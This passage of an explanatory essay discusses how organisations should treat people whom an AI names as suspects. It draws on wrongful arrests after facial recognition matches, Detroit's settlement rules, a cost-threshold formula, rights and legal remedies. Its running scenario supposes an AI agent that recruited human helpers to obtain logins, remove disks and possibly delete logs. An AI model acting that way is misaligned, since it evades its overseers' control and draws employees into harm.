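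The American Civil Liberties Union, which represents several of the people arrested, counts 15 known cases in which American police wrongly arrested somebody after relying on an incorrect match. The count appears in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in July for a Florida man named Robert Dillon. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026), published in September, describes what may be a sixteenth case.

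The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) had found eight cases by January 2025. Some of the newly reported arrests date from 2021, so the rise to 15 doesn't mean that mistakes doubled in 18 months. Most departments don't have to report their searches, so nobody knows how many there have been, and the 15 cases can't be turned into an error rate. The software has also helped to identify guilty people. The Post mentions the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, after which investigators gathered plenty of other evidence and won more than 1,200 convictions.

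One of the Post's eight was a correct match. Miami police wanted the person who had cashed a fraudulent cheque for $36,000, and the software identified Jason Vernau in a bank's video. But he was cashing a genuine cheque for $1,500, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. He spent three days in jail. Like Kellner, he was in the records, but they didn't show that he had done anything wrong.

### How police came to arrest Robert Dillon

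This account comes from Dillon's complaint and gives his side of a case no court has decided. In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a young girl to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. A police officer photographed the surveillance footage playing on a computer screen. In the photographs the man's face was blurred, turned away from the camera and partly in shadow. The restaurant's manager said the man was a regular customer.

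The lead investigator sent the pictures to neighbouring agencies. In December a sergeant at the sheriff's office replied that facial recognition had found a "93% match" with Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. That figure measures how similar two sets of numbers are, not the chance that they belong to the same person. Similarly, if a copy says it is "93% sure" that Osei took the disk, that doesn't mean there is a 93% chance that Osei did.

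The investigator rang Dillon, who said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. In January 2024 another officer showed the manager six photographs, and she picked Dillon's and wrote that she was certain. The other five showed people chosen because they looked like Dillon. The software had matched Dillon to the man in the video because they looked alike, so of the six he was bound to look most like that man. The ACLU argues that the manager's choice therefore repeated the software's match and did not corroborate it. The manager had also been busy working and had not seen everything that happened.

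The investigator also asked for licence-plate records, which showed neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days on either side. The investigator then did nothing for about six months. When he applied for a warrant, he left out the plate search, the phone call, the 300 miles and the manager's remark about a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant, and Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

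The department already had a written "lead only" order, which called the software's results "strictly investigative leads" and told officers not to act on them alone. But it didn't explain what else they needed, and the investigator could point to an eyewitness. In more than half of the 15 known cases, a witness likewise picked the wrong person from a set of photographs.

Other departments have ignored such rules. The Washington Post identified 75 departments that used the software and got records of arrests from 40. The records from 23 were detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. Departments that keep detailed records may not be typical, but those that don't are unlikely to be more careful. A Kentucky prosecutor defended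 the practice to the Post, saying that officers have to be able to use common sense when they compare photographs.

### What Detroit agreed to

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches, after a trained examiner had picked him out of hundreds of faces that the software returned. He sued, and the city settled in 2024 for $300,000 and a set of new rules, without admitting liability. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) contains the main terms:

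- Police may not make an arrest, or ask for a warrant, on a facial recognition lead alone or on a lead combined with a witness's choice from a lineup. They need additional independent and reliable evidence.
- They may not hold a lineup because of a lead unless they already have an independent reason to suspect the person.
- A second examiner and a supervisor must approve each lead.
- Any request for a warrant must include the report on the lead, with the original image, its defects and a warning that the result is not an identification.
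- Police may use the software only for serious violent crimes and the worst kind of home burglary. They could not use it now for a case like Williams's.
- The department must audit its arrests from 2017 to 2023 that followed a lead, and tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.
- The court can enforce the agreement for four years, until June 2028.

Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) adds that police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when they have used facial recognition. Indiana has since passed a law with a similar limit on arrests.

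These rules improve on "lead only" because they state which extra evidence does not count. A company could do the same for an AI's list by ruling out agreement from a second copy of the AI, a colleague's opinion after hearing the name, and a match between the person's job and the act. None of the cases the ACLU knows of since the settlement comes from Detroit. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because such cases can take years to become public.

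Even a good rule can fail if a name is passed on without saying where it came from. Yu and Wessler, two lawyers at the ACLU, describe how police in three Maryland counties came to seek the arrest of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. A bank's investigator told the first county that facial recognition software had identified her. He told the other two only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. She spent six months in jail. Similarly, "the AI named Osei" could easily become "Osei is a suspect in the company's investigation."

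### When the danger justifies acting

Suppose *p* is the probability that a named person helped, C1 is the cost of acting against an innocent person, and C2 is the cost of leaving a helper in place. Acting does harm only if the person is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1. Doing nothing does harm only if the person is a helper, so its expected cost is *p* × C2. Acting is the better choice when

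*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If C1 and C2 are equal, the threshold is 50%. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English judge, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means C1 is ten times C2, the threshold is ten elevenths, or about 91%.

The costs in the next table are invented. C2 is the harm that each measure would *prevent* if the person were a helper, which may be less than the total harm the helper could do. The last two columns apply the thresholds to someone the copy has only named and to someone for whom investigators have also found a payment of the kind they defined beforehand.

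| Measure | C1 | C2 | Threshold | Named only (25%) | Named, with a payment (91%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week limit on access, full pay | 2 | 38 | 5% | Act | Act |
| Suspension, full pay | 20 | 40 | 33% | Don't act | Act |
| Public naming | 400 | 10 | 98% | Don't act | Don't act |

If the company limited the access of all twelve people, it would do 18 units of harm to the nine innocent people and prevent 114 units of harm by the three helpers. If it suspended all twelve, it would do 180 units of harm and prevent 120.

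Suspension is harder to justify than the table suggests, because the table compares each measure with doing nothing. Once the company has limited someone's access, also suspending them does an innocent person another 18 units of harm and prevents only another 2. The threshold for that extra step is therefore 18 out of 20, or 90%, which the person with the payment only just meets. It is usually fairer to compare a severe measure with the next milder one, as here.

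Marsh and Anna Keller are almost certainly below even the 5% threshold, and so are the 48 people in the agent's files whom it didn't name. The others on the list would stay well above 5% even if there had been only two helpers.

### Why rights are more than large costs

The formula can justify almost any measure if C2 is big enough. Suppose a month in jail does an innocent person 100 units of harm, and the company fears a disaster that would do 100,000. The threshold falls to 0.1%. Before anyone questioned the agent, a random employee had a 0.2% chance of being a helper, so the formula would justify jailing all 2,000 people at the company.

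Few people would accept that, even if the sums are right. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps", meaning that a benefit to everybody else is not by itself enough to override them. On this view, 1,996 innocent people have a right not to be jailed for a danger they did nothing to create.

A defender of the formula can answer that C1 was too low because it should include the injustice as well as the lost month. Raising C1 helps, but a large enough C2 will still outweigh any finite C1. Whoever estimates the danger then decides how much protection everyone else has, and people who fear an AI system can easily imagine very large dangers. But treating every right as absolute is also hard to defend. In *J.L.* the Supreme Court left open whether police would need the same evidence if an anonymous caller reported a bomb.

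It seems best to first use rights to determine which measures a given kind of evidence allows, then use the formula to help choose among them. Under this approach, nobody can be jailed without evidence about them in particular, however great the danger. A person's access can be limited for a short time, on full pay, with much less evidence, since nobody has a right to a particular password.

### The danger of waiting

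Caution towards the people on the list is also risky. A helper who keeps his access could give the agent new logins, delete the logs or carry out another disk. Each takes minutes and may be irreversible. The FBI was wrong to do nothing about the report of Robert Hanssen's unexplained cash, which a supervisor dismissed. The report would not have justified an arrest, but it would have justified a milder measure, such as reviewing his computer searches.

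Pursuing the wrong person also delays finding the right one. While the FBI investigated Brian Kelley, the real spy kept his job.

The company can often reduce the danger without singling anyone out. It can replace the shared night-shift account with three separate ones and require two people to sign for any disk that leaves the building. Those changes apply equally to Osei and his two colleagues, and also to any helper the agent never named.

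The company can change Anna Kellner's password and have a second person confirm the requests she approves. These steps work whatever the truth is. If she helped knowingly, she can't do it again alone. If the agent tricked her, it can't repeat the trick so easily, and if somebody borrowed her account, that person loses access. The investigators should then ask her about the message that carried a manager's name. Keller and Marsh need no restrictions.

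Even a mild restriction can do harm. Colleagues may guess the reason, and someone who did help the AI may take it as a warning, so the company should copy the records before imposing it. Temporary measures also tend to last, as Kelley's suspension did, so the company should set a time limit at the start, such as two weeks, and extend it only if somebody outside the investigation agrees that new evidence justifies it. Nobody should lose pay, because the company benefits from the precaution and should bear the cost.

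### What a named person should be able to expect

The first protection is confidentiality. Only people who need the names for their work should have them, and others can work from a list with letters in place of names. English law supports this, since the UK Supreme Court held in *Bloomberg v ZXC* (2022) that people under criminal investigation can generally expect privacy until they are charged. American law protects suspects much less, and police there often publish a photograph as soon as they make an arrest.

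If the company or the police take any action against a person because of the list, they should tell that person that an AI supplied the name. The Washington Post found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants that they had used facial recognition software. In St. Louis, the police complaint against Christopher Gatlin stated only that someone had identified him in a video of an assault. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he removed an ankle monitor while on release.

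A recording of police questioning the only witness saved Gatlin. The victim had a brain injury and told officers he remembered little. He first put Gatlin's photograph aside and pointed to another man's, but a detective encouraged him to think again. The recording surfaced months after the arrest. A judge who watched it immediately excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the case.

For an AI, the complete set of prompts and answers is the equivalent of that recording. Osei should be able to see every question that came before his name, where the name came from, how many copies the investigators asked and how many of those copies named someone else. He should also see the results of any calibration trial. He doesn't need the other eleven names. The company can also hold back details that would help a real accomplice destroy evidence, but only while that risk lasts.

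He also needs a chance to answer before anyone decides. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has required American government employers to explain the evidence and listen to a reply before they dismiss anyone who can be fired only for good cause. Somebody also has to check the reply and record it. Dillon told the investigator by telephone about his scar, and according to his complaint the call never appeared in the file.

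Checking an identification can be quick. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes the complaint of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman whom police arrested for bank thefts in North Dakota. She was in custody for about six months, including some time over alleged probation violations in Tennessee. Prosecutors dropped the theft charges after she and her lawyer produced bank records from before her arrest that placed her in Tennessee during the thefts.

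Someone outside the investigation should then review the decision, with the power to restore a login or end a suspension the same day. The reviewer needs to see what supports the named person, because a review of only the evidence against them adds little.

### Correcting the records

When investigators clear somebody, they have to correct every record the accusation has reached. A court order may not be enough. Payne's article shows a judge's order to erase the Florida father's case alongside a police report that should have been erased but wasn't. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reports that officials have erased Dillon's arrest record, but his mugshot is still online and people still approach him about the case.

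When an AI system is involved, the false name may also be in the agent's memory store and compaction summaries, in the investigators' own AI tools, and in text that a developer later uses for training. A news article that put Osei's name beside the theft could lead future models to repeat the accusation, as happened to the reporter Martin Bernklau. Investigators should correct all the working copies but keep one sealed original, because Osei may need it to prove how the mistake happened.

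A false name is also a reason to recheck other names from the same source. Investigators who find that a summary turned Kellner into Keller should check every other surname in it. Detroit's audit of its old cases applies the same idea to arrests.

### Legal remedies

Someone the company falsely accuses may be able to sue for defamation, which broadly means harming a person's reputation by making a false statement of fact to others. If a manager had repeated the accusation against Osei and colleagues had believed it, Osei would have a stronger case than Mark Walters did. People who repeat a defamatory statement are usually responsible for it themselves, so "the AI said so" is not a complete defence. But American law generally protects an honest report to the police, or to colleagues who need to know, unless the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about the truth. This protection is much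 less likely to cover an e-mail to all staff. Without it, a company might keep quiet about a real helper for fear of a lawsuit.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them and have inaccurate data corrected, without proving damage to their reputation. The organisation must normally pass the correction on to everyone it gave the data to. While it checks a disputed fact, the person can ask it to stop using the data for most purposes. The regulation also limits fully automated decisions with serious effects, so a company could not usually let software suspend everyone on the list. The complaint over Arve Hjalmar Holmen relies on the regulation's duty of accuracy. Police work comes under separate rules. The United States has no general federal equivalent, although California gives residents, including employees, a right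 to correct data that larger businesses hold.

People can also sue the police, but lawsuits are slow. Nijeer Parks, whom New Jersey police arrested in 2019 after a false match, settled for $300,000 about five years later. Lipps, who says she lost her home and car while in jail, sued the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million in September 2026. In December, Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported that the city had asked the court to dismiss the case.

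A company can promise at the outset, without waiting for a court, to reimburse anyone it clears for any lost pay and reasonable legal costs, and to give them a written statement that the accusation was wrong. It can also send that statement to everyone who heard the name.
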